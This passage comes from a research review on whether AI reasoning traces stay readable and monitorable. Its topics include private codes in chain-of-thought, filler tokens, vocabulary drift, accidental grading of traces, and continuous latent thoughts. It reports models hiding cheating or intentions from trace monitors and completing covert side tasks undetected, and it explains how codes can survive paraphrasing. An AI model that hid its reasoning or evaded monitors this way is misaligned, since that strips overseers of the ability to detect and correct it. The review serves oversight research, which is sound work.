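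If accuracy is unchanged after retraining, there may therefore have been no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing. A drop in accuracy may mean that the paraphraser removed a code or that it damaged the reasoning. If paraphrasing removes at least a fifth of a code and the code's benefit shrinks in proportion, the full benefit is at most five times the measured loss. A loss of 1 percentage point would then mean a benefit of at most 5 points. But the benefit may not shrink in proportion, because a code that repeats the same information in several places could lose a fifth of its signals and still work perfectly.

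Anwar and colleagues planted these codes by fine-tuning, and codes that arise during reinforcement learning might be more fragile. Their results still make Anthropic's findings less conclusive, because a code in the choice of facts or the order of approaches could have survived paraphrasing. Mathematical traces, however, probably offer fewer such choices than loan summaries do.

### Whether meaningless tokens can help

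*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) provides direct evidence that meaningless text can help a model. The researchers tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in short pieces of code. The models had to answer without reasoning in text, but in some tests the researchers inserted filler before the answer, such as a list of animals or the digits of pi. The filler was the same for every problem, so it couldn't contain anything about the solution.

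Some models gained up to 13 percentage points from filler. Filler also helped Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule in its answers without losing accuracy on the main task. A model can therefore do extra work that leaves no readable evidence, though the researchers don't claim that this would let it evade a monitor in realistic conditions.

The benefit depended heavily on the task and the filler. With Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting variables, but none helped with nested arithmetic. In multiplication, the kinds of filler that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples raised it most when the prompt had ten. With another Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy almost to zero because the model stopped using the required answer format.

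Extra computation can't explain all of these effects. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, so the model could not have worked on the problem at those positions. The filler may have helped by changing the position of the answer or how the model distributed its attention.

This complicates the test with dots. If accuracy fell after researchers replaced the text with dots, the original text might have contained a private code, or dots might be a poor filler for that model. Researchers would need to try several kinds of filler.

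It is also unclear whether training teaches models to use meaningless text. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain fillers but produced no lasting benefit when researchers tested the model afterwards. A model that Anthropic trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering performed poorly compared with models that reasoned in words. Baherwani and colleagues also found that filler couldn't match ordinary reasoning. If odd text in a long trace provides extra computation, it probably adds a little to the readable steps rather than replacing them.

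### Comparing what two readers gain

A private code should help the model that wrote it more than it helps an equally capable model that doesn't know the code. Anwar and colleagues turn this into a measurement. They give both models the same problems with and without the trace, ask for immediate answers and calculate

normalized gap = 1 − (outsider's gain in accuracy ÷ writer's gain in accuracy)

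If a trace raises the writer's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the outsider's by 25, the gap is 0.5. A gap near 0 means the outsider benefits from the trace about as much as the writer does, and a gap near 1 means the outsider gets almost none of that benefit.

In one experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to track coin flips in code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model's traces raised its own accuracy by 52 points but raised the accuracy of a model that hadn't learned the code by only about 4 points, so the gap was 0.92. In a test with a simpler code, when models that hadn't learned it had more time to reason about the trace, they gained more from it and more often worked out what the code words meant.

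The measure doesn't depend on whether text looks strange, because the writer and the outsider should both be able to ignore "vantage" if it contributes nothing. But an unfamiliar style can make the gap between them look too large. An outsider was right only 48% of the time with loan summaries that used the heading code, but 65% of the time when it first rewrote them in its own style. The writer may also have an advantage because it is used to its own vestigial text.

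Anwar and colleagues validated the method on codes they planted or simulated. They include an excerpt from o3 only as an example of text that might contain a code. Applying the method to o3 would require running the model on its own raw traces, which only OpenAI can readily do.

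## Whether drift is the default or a product of particular training choices

Outsiders can't rerun o3's training to find out what produced its wording. Schoen, who read o3's traces at Apollo, and the bloggers 1a3orn and nostalgebraist argued about the cause at length online in 2026. Schoen thinks that rewarding answers normally changes what a model's words mean unless the developer acts to prevent it. The bloggers think that OpenAI's models are unusual, and that a model's starting point and the quality of its training explain the difference. If Schoen is right, a developer that scales up reinforcement learning and leaves the traces alone should expect them to become less readable, whereas the bloggers' view implies that sensible training may be enough to keep them readable.

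### The case that drift is the default

Schoen expects familiar words to acquire meanings that an outside reader can't recover, but he doesn't expect models to invent a language from nothing. He doesn't treat o3's loops as typical, since he blames safety training for most of them. He compares o3's traces from before safety training to the notes he types on his phone, in a shorthand he developed for himself and that probably nobody else could read. A model could develop a similar shorthand without trying to hide anything, and a monitor would still miss evidence of misbehaviour.

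His evidence comes from three developers. During o3's capability training, "watchers" and similar words gained new uses. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's traces hard to read and added countermeasures when it built R1. Meta saw gibberish increase in its coding model until it filtered out the attempts that contained it. Only the o3 case clearly involves changes in meaning. The other two mainly show that rewarding answers can let unreadable text through.

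Schoen also argues that a reward for correct answers doesn't favour the polite, tidy English of a chat assistant, so a readable trace in that style suggests that something else in training rewarded it. OpenAI's newer models write more like this than o3 did, which makes him suspect that training put pressure on their traces. He worries that the rival explanation shields developers from criticism, because people who take readable traces as a sign of competent training have less reason to ask how the developer got them.

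### The case that OpenAI's models are the exception

Nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other model families, and found none nearly as strange as o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some were probably trained with far more reinforcement learning. If drift like o3's were the default, at least one of their developers should have produced it by following a simple recipe and not worrying about readability. R1-Zero was trained in nearly this way, and Nostalgebraist considers its traces much more readable than o3's, including the o3 traces from before safety training.

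Nostalgebraist argues that the need to solve problems puts few constraints on wording at current levels of ability, so wording can develop differently depending on the starting model and the details of training. Nostalgebraist doesn't claim that reinforcement learning naturally leads to polished English. The influence of the starting model fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point.

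1a3orn puts more weight on inheritance. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a new model on selected text, which can include an earlier model's traces. 1a3orn thinks this stage, called midtraining, largely determines the style of a trace, and therefore counts the odd vocabulary that o3 and GPT-5 share as a single piece of evidence rather than two. Because Jose's results for R1 failed to replicate, o3 and its successors are the only case 1a3orn still accepts of something like a new language. Even there, 1a3orn regards "watchers" as jargon that took very little invention.

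1a3orn's evidence comes from DeepSeek V3.2, an openly available model whose training included a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. Given puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model began with fairly complete sentences. Later in the same trace, it dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and shortened the animals' names. This shorthand saved almost no tokens, although it looks like a private code for saving them. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, "Dg" and "Fs" are two each, and "Cat" and "Ct" are both one. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, and 1a3orn's version with the words written out took 89.

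The traces also contained occasional Chinese. In one that another reader found, a model misspelled 也不知道 (roughly "don't know either") as 也不知到. The last characters sound alike, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from people's hurried notes. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating human shorthand rather than inventing its own.

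This is good evidence against an efficient invented code, but it is less relevant to Schoen's claim. The changes happened within single traces, so they don't show how the model's language changed during training. They also involve abbreviations and grammar, whereas Schoen is mainly concerned with meaning. Even shorthand borrowed from people can be impossible for a reader to understand, as Schoen's phone notes would be.

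The two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Neither expects a wholly new language soon or thinks o3's loops were useful. Schoen even thinks simple measures could probably prevent drift without much loss of performance, though he doubts developers will be disciplined enough to use them. The two sides still disagree about whether the milder changes in o3's vocabulary would appear in most models trained on answers alone.

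### What Anthropic has disclosed

Claude's traces are usually closer to ordinary English than o3's, and both sides of the debate have an explanation. Anthropic has said that it rewarded earlier models' traces directly and stopped with the Claude 4.5 series. The newer models remained readable, which nostalgebraist took as a sign that a good starting point is enough. But those models had also learned from the earlier models' traces. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a forum post, suggests that Anthropic may be the only company that fine-tunes on such readable reasoning. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces Anthropic showed without summarizing, was much easier to read than OpenAI's o1. It also offers a simpler explanation, that Claude's traces are usually much shorter than o3's.

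Nostalgebraist counts inherited plain English as a good starting point, while Schoen can count it as the delayed effect of pressure on an earlier model. Both explanations predict the same traces from Claude, so those traces aren't evidence for one over the other.

Anthropic's later disclosures show that the pressure did not fully stop either.

| Model | What Anthropic has disclosed about its traces |
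|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Graders had access to traces, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic continued its practice of not training on traces |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One error exposed under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and a second was the one that later affected Mythos Preview |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The error that later affected Mythos Preview |
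| Claude Mythos Preview | Reward code could see traces in about 8% of episodes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Traces leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes |

The entry for Opus 4.5 comes from a clarification Anthropic added to the model's system card in December 2025. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the incidents up to Mythos Preview. The last figure comes from a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by Webull, an investment site. The summary adds that new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses the same part of the report and describes traces as having been exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

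For Mythos Preview, the error was confined to office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic writes that preference models, which predict what people will prefer, received the traces as input in some cases. The company doesn't know whether this significantly affected the model's reasoning. It also disclosed a second exception to its rule against training on traces, this one deliberate. Some of the fine-tuning data came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that selected it had access to the reasoning.

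Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Redwood Research authors, guesses that other influences matter more than the accidents or their size. One is spillover, in which rewarding a tidy visible response can also tidy the trace, because training changes weights that both share. Greenblatt expects spillover to be strong in Claude, which doesn't sharply separate the two and sometimes does its thinking in the response. He also suspects that the examples used to start off new models include cases where the model clearly reasoned about something without writing it down. If he is right, Claude's traces have been under pressure all along, regardless of Anthropic's policy. However, his evidence is indirect, and his guess is mainly about how much reasoning Claude writes down rather than the words it uses.

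The newest Claude models weaken any simple contrast between strange OpenAI models and plain Anthropic ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 writes denser reasoning than earlier models, with more jargon and a telegraphic style, and on rare occasions a passage is almost completely illegible. This style still looks more like compression than like "marinade". Schoen could point out that traces became less readable as the known exposure fell from 8% to 2.7%. But the second figure is a lower bound, the models differ in many other ways, and two points are too few to establish a trend.

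Mythos 5's denser text did not make it better at concealment. In tests with a secret side task, it was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

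### Why finished models can't settle the dispute

Much less is known about other developers. As of late 2025, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had said whether it trained on reasoning traces. Google also shows users summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so readers can learn little about the original text from them. Nostalgebraist agrees that outsiders cannot know what pressure most other developers applied. DeepSeek has published more than most, but it used a language reward and readable starting examples, so R1 and V3.2 are poor tests of what happens without countermeasures.

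Schoen therefore treats readable traces from Gemini and Grok as no evidence either way. Nostalgebraist objects that this protects the default-drift view from any possible observation. If a model writes unreadable traces, that supports the view. If it writes readable ones, the developer must have used countermeasures, or might have. R1 has been used in both ways: Schoen cited Jose's unreadable samples as support, and when nostalgebraist replied that R1 is normally readable, Schoen pointed to DeepSeek's countermeasures. Nostalgebraist also noted that Jose's scores for R1-Zero and R1 were nearly the same, at 4.59 and 4.30. Anyone who trusted those scores would have to conclude that the countermeasures had done little. (Bad hosting may have distorted both.)

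The complaint is fair about finished models whose training is secret. Suppose that 80% of developers put enough pressure on traces to keep them readable, and that without this pressure drift always makes them unreadable. The default-drift view then predicts readable traces from 80% of models. Suppose the rival view predicts 90%. One readable model multiplies the odds in favour of the rival view by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and ten independent ones multiply them by about 3.2. If only 20% of developers applied such pressure, a single readable model would multiply the odds by 4.5. So the strength of the evidence from nostalgebraist's wide reading depends heavily on how many developers apply this pressure, which nobody outside the companies knows. The evidence is weaker still because models that learned from one another's text aren't independent.

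The rival view, that drift comes from particular training choices, is also hard to test. The "messy details" of training can explain a readable model as easily as an unreadable one, and nobody can refute the claim that o3 is the result of poor training without inspecting that training. Both views can be put to a real test only on runs where the starting model and every source of pressure are known.

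Even sincere statements from developers may not establish whether training put pressure on a model's reasoning traces. In a post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' traces free of this pressure, but OpenAI later discovered that it had made a similar mistake.

### Ways to keep traces readable, and what they cost

A developer can first train a model on clean examples, as DeepSeek did with R1, so that reinforcement learning begins from plain English. The reward may then do little to push the model away from it. But the model learns the examples' faults as well as their style. If an earlier model had learned to leave its doubts or intentions out of its traces, a new model trained on those traces could learn the same habit. One commenter on Redwood's work suggested that even good examples might teach a model that reasoning should look nice,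 but wasn't sure how much this matters.

Filtering out those examples is an obvious precaution, but it works best when the strange text is rare. If almost every trace from o3 contains some odd vocabulary, a strict filter would leave OpenAI with little to train on, and a lenient one would let the vocabulary through to the next model.

Filtering traces by their content can also do harm. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the cheating is explicit in half of those traces. The filter removes those 50 attempts. Of the 950 that remain, 50 still involve cheating, but it isn't explicit in any of their traces. A model trained to imitate this data would cheat in about 5% of attempts instead of 10%, which looks like an improvement, but a monitor that reads the traces would now catch none of the cheating instead of half.

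A more direct approach is to reward readability. In an early attempt, *Prover-Verifier Games* (Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. A "sneaky" version of the strong model tried to get wrong solutions accepted, and the weaker model learned from its mistakes. People with limited time found the honest solutions easier to check than solutions from a model trained only for correctness, but accuracy fell somewhat. Schoen cites this loss of accuracy as a reason to doubt that competent training produces readability without a tradeoff. However, the experiment studied solutions written for a reader rather than the long private traces of a modern reasoning model.

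It is uncertain how much is lost by training a model to keep its reasoning readable. DeepSeek's language reward had at most a small effect on performance, and Theorem 3 of Sullivan and Koller doesn't give a figure. Schoen expects a small loss in performance, which seems reasonable. The loss of honesty in the trace may be larger, but he also regards that as an open question.

Grading traces for readability can teach a model to hide cheating. A developer may want to reward only plain wording, but a language model that grades the whole trace might also mark down a clear sentence such as "I'll skip the tests". The model being trained can raise its score by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence. Baker and colleagues observed the latter when they rewarded traces that looked innocent. If the same happened with a readability grader, traces would become easier to read but less informative,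 with no odd wording to make a reader suspicious.

Grading the trace probably does limited harm when the model needs the trace to do its work. Redwood Research distinguishes a model's propensity to write down its reasoning from its need to do so. Grading should mostly suppress thoughts that the model can leave out with little loss in performance, such as a remark about its motives. It is less likely to teach the model to carry out a long, difficult plan without writing any of it down.

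A developer could reduce the danger by rewarding a trace only for how well a separate model can use it to reach the answer. This would reward useful steps rather than an innocent tone. But a trace can include every step needed to reach the answer and still omit why the model chose that approach. Schoen has suggested training another model to translate drifted traces back into ordinary language. This puts no pressure on the original trace as long as the translation doesn't affect the reward. The translator could still obscure important details, as some official summaries do.

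### OpenAI's accidental experiment

OpenAI built a system to detect training on traces, scanned past runs with it, and found that graders for several recent models had been able to read the traces. These graders were language models whose scores contributed to the reward. OpenAI investigated the effect and published its findings in 2026, after sharing an early draft with outside researchers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence.

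OpenAI argues that the error did little damage because access to the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and because its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company also reran the training and found the same score. It did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version, in which the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

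Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The evidence rules out a large effect that ordinary measurements would detect, but both tests could have missed a small, selective one.

Suppose a version of GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and got a lower score whenever it did. The wish would then appear in only 15 of every million attempts overall. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which would be right if the share were 1%.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the wish but still have it. Its monitorability score might not change, because the rest of its reasoning would be the same.

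OpenAI's comparison of graders is too coarse to detect a small effect from the traces. A grader that saw the traces agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without access and with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. If those two disagree 3% of the time, a 1% effect from the traces could easily go unnoticed. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run may have involved ten trillion tokens. On that assumption, a 1% effect on 1.5% of the run would amount to 1.5 billion tokens. He thinks the affected training could be larger than the runs in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure damages monitoring.

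OpenAI also trained models with deliberate pressure on their traces. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents did in any released model, and the properties the researchers measured, including how confident the reasoning sounds, did not change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties. Rare remarks about a model's goals may change at a different speed, and he would like OpenAI to test them directly. He puts the chance that the accident suppressed such remarks at about 3%. Even if it did, he expects that the model's trace would usually still reveal an attempt to do something harmful.

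These conclusions depend partly on trusting OpenAI, because it answered the reviewer's most important questions before publication but has not shared the evidence behind some claims. The reviewer considers the case reasonable if readers assume the best about the missing information, but unconvincing if they suspect that OpenAI selectively reported its evidence. He also thinks spillover from graded responses and fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs may well affect monitorability more than this small amount of direct grading.

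The study is little help in settling the dispute over wording, since it measured what a monitor can detect rather than whether words kept their meanings. It does suggest that weak, accidental grading is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's newer models sound tidier than o3. Schoen's explanation would require stronger or more sustained pressure, such as spillover or fine-tuning on selected traces.

Developers can easily prevent the reward code from accidentally receiving the reasoning trace. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, this would almost certainly catch at least one. If 0.01% do, the chance is only about 1%. A more scalable test is to alter the trace, leave the rest of the attempt unchanged and see whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a process able to catch most of the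 faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

### Training runs that could separate the two views

The cleanest test would start copies of one capable base model from different examples and then train them on the same hard problems.

| Starting examples | Reward | Prediction if drift is the default | Prediction if the starting point decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Answers only | Words steadily acquire new meanings | Meanings stay mostly the same |
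| Traces with o3's vocabulary | Answers only | The inherited words keep changing | The inherited words persist with similar uses |
| Plain English | Answers and readability | Much plainer than with answers only | About the same as with answers only |

The first row matters most. The run would need to be long and repeated with several random seeds. To rule out spillover, a separate frozen model could write the response that users see, so that training never rewards the model being trained for sounding like an assistant. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on how much change counts as drift. Schoen calls the drift he expects "significant" without giving a threshold, and 1a3orn already expects some words to take on slightly more specialized senses.

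Researchers could track a word's meaning by sampling its uses at regular points in training and asking readers what the word refers to in each sample, without telling them which checkpoint the sample came from. Ordinary words such as "grader" would serve as a control.

The error in Mythos Preview exposed traces in office tasks but not in most programming tasks, so Anthropic could use it to test whether pressure keeps reasoning readable. It could compare the model's traces with those of an earlier model without the error. If pressure does keep reasoning readable, and its effects stay partly within the kind of task where it occurred, Mythos Preview's traces should compare better for readability in the affected tasks than in the others. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, since the effects could have spread to all the tasks.

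OpenAI could check 1a3orn's account that GPT-5 inherited its strange words by looking at the model's traces from just before its reinforcement learning began. If "marinade" and "illusions" were already common, GPT-5 inherited them. If they were absent and appeared during training, GPT-5 would be a second case of drift toward the same words as o3, and 1a3orn could no longer count the two models as one piece of evidence.

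## How continuous thoughts distilled from text relate to words

The dispute over o3 is partly about how far a model's starting text determines what it writes after reinforcement learning. The same question arises for models that reason in continuous thoughts, because the best-studied ones also learn from written reasoning. A continuous thought can correspond closely or loosely to words, though it has no wording of its own that could become strange. To judge whether reinforcement learning weakens this correspondence, researchers need to know how strong it was beforehand.

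### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

A transformer reads each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through its layers. The last layer produces another list of numbers, the hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that appears in many of these experiments, both lists have 768 entries. To write text, the model turns the hidden state into token probabilities, and the embedding of the token that the software picks becomes the next input:

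hidden state → probabilities → one token → its embedding → next input

Picking a token discards information. If the hidden state gives "36" a probability of 60% and "32" a probability of 40%, and the software picks "36", the next input is the same as if the model had been certain. A continuous thought skips the middle of the sequence:

hidden state → next input

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess models, explains that the vector enters the model just as a word's embedding would, but without a word being selected. The last layer can therefore pass information back to the first without the model writing a token, which removes the bottleneck that Korbak and colleagues' argument for oversight relied on. One of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can convey at most 15.6 bits. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers could in principle hold 12,288 bits, though a model may use very little of this.

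Some designs stay closer to words. *INTACT* (2026) describes one, Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds back an average of word embeddings weighted by each word's probability. In the example above, the next input would be 60% "36" and 40% "32". The two designs researchers have probed most, Coconut and CODI, feed back the hidden state itself.

### How Coconut replaces written steps

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". They first trained GPT-2 to imitate written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors, starting from the beginning of the solution. For school arithmetic, two thoughts took the place of each step. The baker's problem would go through these stages:

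| Stage | Between the question and the answer | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 20 = 16 | Both steps and the answer |
| First | Two thoughts, then 36 − 20 = 16 | The second step and the answer |
| Second | Four thoughts | The answer |
| Third and final | Six thoughts | The answer |

The loss is computed only on the text after the thoughts. In the first stage, the model has to begin the second step with "36", so training favours thoughts that make this number available. In the later stages, the loss depends only on the answer. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective does not push thoughts to compress the text they replace. It favours whatever information helps the model predict the text that follows, which could be 36, the numbers 3 and 12 before they are multiplied, or something with no verbal equivalent.

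However, Coconut needed the written steps to learn. On GSM8K, it reached 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for a model trained to answer directly. A model trained without the stages, on six thoughts and the answer from the start, scored only 14.4%. The researchers therefore had no successful arithmetic model that had learned continuous reasoning from answers alone, so they could not compare such a model's thoughts with Coconut's.

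### What CODI's training constrains

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, avoided the stages by training one model in two modes at once. In teacher mode, it learns to write out a solution and an answer. In student mode, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

The first two are the cross-entropy losses of supervised fine-tuning. L_teacher covers the written solution and the answer, and L_student covers only the answer. The third compares the two modes at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", which comes just before the answer:

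L_KD = (1/M) · Σ |h_teacher − h_student|

The sum runs over the model's M layers, and h is the internal state at the colon in each layer. This term adjusts only the student's side to match the teacher's.

| Position | What training asks for |
|---|---|
| Written solution, teacher mode | Match the example token by token |
| Six thoughts, student mode | Nothing directly |
| Colon, student mode | Match the teacher's state in every layer |
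| Answer, both modes | Match the reference answer |

Training still shapes the thoughts, because the states at the colon and the answer depend on them. But any six vectors that lead to the right state at the colon would satisfy the loss, even if none of them resembles "36". A successor, *SIM-CoT* (2025), adds a loss that ties each thought to a written step. Shen and colleagues also removed the final step of each solution from CODI's training text, so that the teacher can't copy the answer from it. When they left that step in, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

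If CODI's thoughts resemble words, this is probably because the same weights also learn to write solutions. In an ablation that supports this, Shen and colleagues trained a student to match a separate, fixed teacher without learning to write solutions itself. The student's decoded thoughts were no longer meaningful, but its accuracy was also only 27.1%, compared with 42.2% when it did learn to write solutions. Its thoughts may therefore have been meaningless because it reasoned poorly. A student that reasoned well without ever learning to write solutions would be a better test.

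### Turning a thought back into words

Researchers mostly measure token alignment by projecting a thought onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does with intermediate layers. They multiply the thought h by the model's output vector u for each word and convert the results to probabilities:

P(word) = exp(h · u_word) ÷ Σ exp(h · u)

They then list the five or ten most probable tokens. Another measure is the cosine similarity between the thought and a word's embedding e, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

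cosine = (h · e) ÷ (|h| · |e|)

These two measures can give different impressions. Suppose a thought has three numbers, (1, 2, 10), and the vocabulary has two words, "36" at (1, 2, 0) and "20" at (2, 1, 0), with the same vectors for input and output. The dot products with the thought are 5 and 4, so the projection ranks "36" first, with a probability of 73%. But the cosine similarity between "36" and the thought is only about 0.22, because the thought's largest number is in a position where both words have 0. A projection always produces a ranking, even if no word describes the vector well.

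*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives a full example from a Coconut model based on GPT-2. The problem asks how long Carmen spent solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus if a crossword takes her 10 minutes and a sudoku takes 5. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model fed six vectors back as input and computed a seventh from the last one.

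| Vector | Top token | Others in the top three include | Matching part of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer marker | 3, 10 | Inputs to 10 × 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | Result of 10 × 3 |
| 3 | End-of-text marker | "whereas" | None |
| 4 | Answer marker | 5, 8 | Inputs to 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | Result of 5 × 8 |
| 6 | Answer marker | 30 | One input to 30 + 40 |
| 7 | 70 | 74 | Result of 30 + 40 |

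The model answered 70. The decoded numbers closely follow the written solution but lack the multiplication and addition signs, which a reader has to supply.

A table like this shows that some thoughts decode to sensible words. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model also uses what those words express, for example that it adds 30 and 40 because its thoughts contain them. Monitoring depends on the stronger claim that the words capture everything important in the thoughts, which also needs its own evidence.

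### How often thoughts decode to the right numbers

Shen and colleagues checked whether the right intermediate results appeared among the top five tokens for problems that CODI had answered correctly. They did in 97.1% of problems with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. If a match required every result to appear, much of this decline is expected, because longer problems have more results that could be missing. The rate per result would then be about 97%, 92% and 91%.

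Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a harder test on four models, which came from applying Coconut and CODI to both GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They looked for a complete solution among the top ten tokens of each thought, and the inputs to each calculation had to appear before its result. They accepted alternative solutions and ignored arithmetic signs, which the thoughts rarely contained.

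| Search | How often a complete solution appeared |
|---|---|
| Correct answers, Coconut on GPT-2 | 65%, or 93% if inputs could come from the question |
| Correct answers, the other three models | 8% to 17%, or 65% to 71% if inputs could come from the question |
| Wrong answers, with inputs from the question | 24% to 36% |
| Solutions to other problems, best of five | 2% to 8% |

A list of ten tokens for every thought could contain many solutions by chance, but the low rate in the last row shows that it usually didn't. In three of the four models, though, the thoughts mainly encoded results, and the search relied on the question to complete the equations. When a model answered wrongly but its thoughts contained the correct solution, they represented an incorrect one more strongly.

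Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested a method that, unlike that search, doesn't require knowing the right solution in advance. It generates possible calculations for each decoded number, then changes a number in the question to check whether the decoded result changes as predicted. If Carmen's time per crossword is changed to 12 minutes, for instance, 30 should become 36 and 70 should become 76. For Coconut on GPT-2, they verified a solution in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% when it had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model cut the share of problems with a verified solution by up to 49 points, while CODI's share hardly changed.

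For small models trained on written arithmetic, the evidence is therefore good that thoughts often decode to sensible numbers. It is less good for long calculations. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a tiny CODI model on a task where each result feeds into the next:

new result = (previous result × next input + 1), modulo 50

With inputs 3, 7 and 4, the first calculation gives 22. The second gives 89, which becomes 39 after subtracting 50. When a problem had two or three such steps, the researchers could decode the intermediate results from the thoughts. With four or more, they could reliably decode only the last one or two.

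Liang and Pan argue that the model could skip some of the history because certain calculations erase it. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the earlier number no longer matters. With a prime modulus, however, multiplying by anything except zero keeps every earlier number distinct. In those harder versions, accuracy fell and the intermediate results became difficult or impossible to decode. When a result is missing, then, the model may have found a shortcut or failed to carry out the calculation.

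Geometric comparisons also give mixed results. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) averages small groups of thoughts and finds that the averages closely resemble the internal states of a model writing out the same steps. It concludes that thoughts are faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning. However, some of the resemblance may arise because both models read the same question. A forum post, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, reports that decoding tools trained on ordinary text tokens worked better on CODI's thoughts than tools trained on the thoughts themselves. Its author takes this to suggest that thoughts remain close to text tokens.

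Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Coconut. When they plotted the thoughts of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters alongside its word embeddings, the thoughts lay far from the words. But the same was true when they fed back hidden states in a model without Coconut training, so the training did not create the distance. The Llama model also uses different vectors for input and output words, so a hidden state can be far from every input embedding and still strongly predict one word.

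### Whether the model uses those numbers

*The Weight of Silence* observes that researchers widely treat continuous thoughts as a scratchpad the model uses while it works. Decoding a number from a thought doesn't establish this, because the model could have calculated the number elsewhere and merely left a copy in the thought. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) tested a control model whose hidden states did not feed back into its input. Correct intermediate results appeared among its decoded tokens even more often than among CODI's. Such results can therefore be decoded from a model that has no continuous thoughts in the usual sense. In every model tested, successive positions also matched successive steps of the written solution much less closely later in the sequence.

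Removing or changing the thoughts is a better test of whether the model uses them, and the results depend heavily on the task. In the same study, removing CODI's thoughts lowered its accuracy on arithmetic from 41.8% to 25.6%, but its accuracy at following links through a graph stayed at 80.0%.

The most striking evidence for Coconut came from graph-like logic puzzles about invented categories, with several possible paths from each category. Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words after one or two continuous thoughts. After the first thought, it spread its probability over several next categories, with the most likely at 0.33. After the second, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different path. They interpreted this as searching several options at once. In their comparison, however, a version trained in the same stages but without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%, compared with 97.0%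 for Coconut.

Later work weakens the case for the search interpretation. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that removing all of Coconut's thoughts on these puzzles changed at most 1.0% of predictions in any of four models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any thoughts to reach their usual answers on two sets of logic puzzles, whereas models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their written steps. The models may search while reading the question, but they don't need the thoughts to do so.

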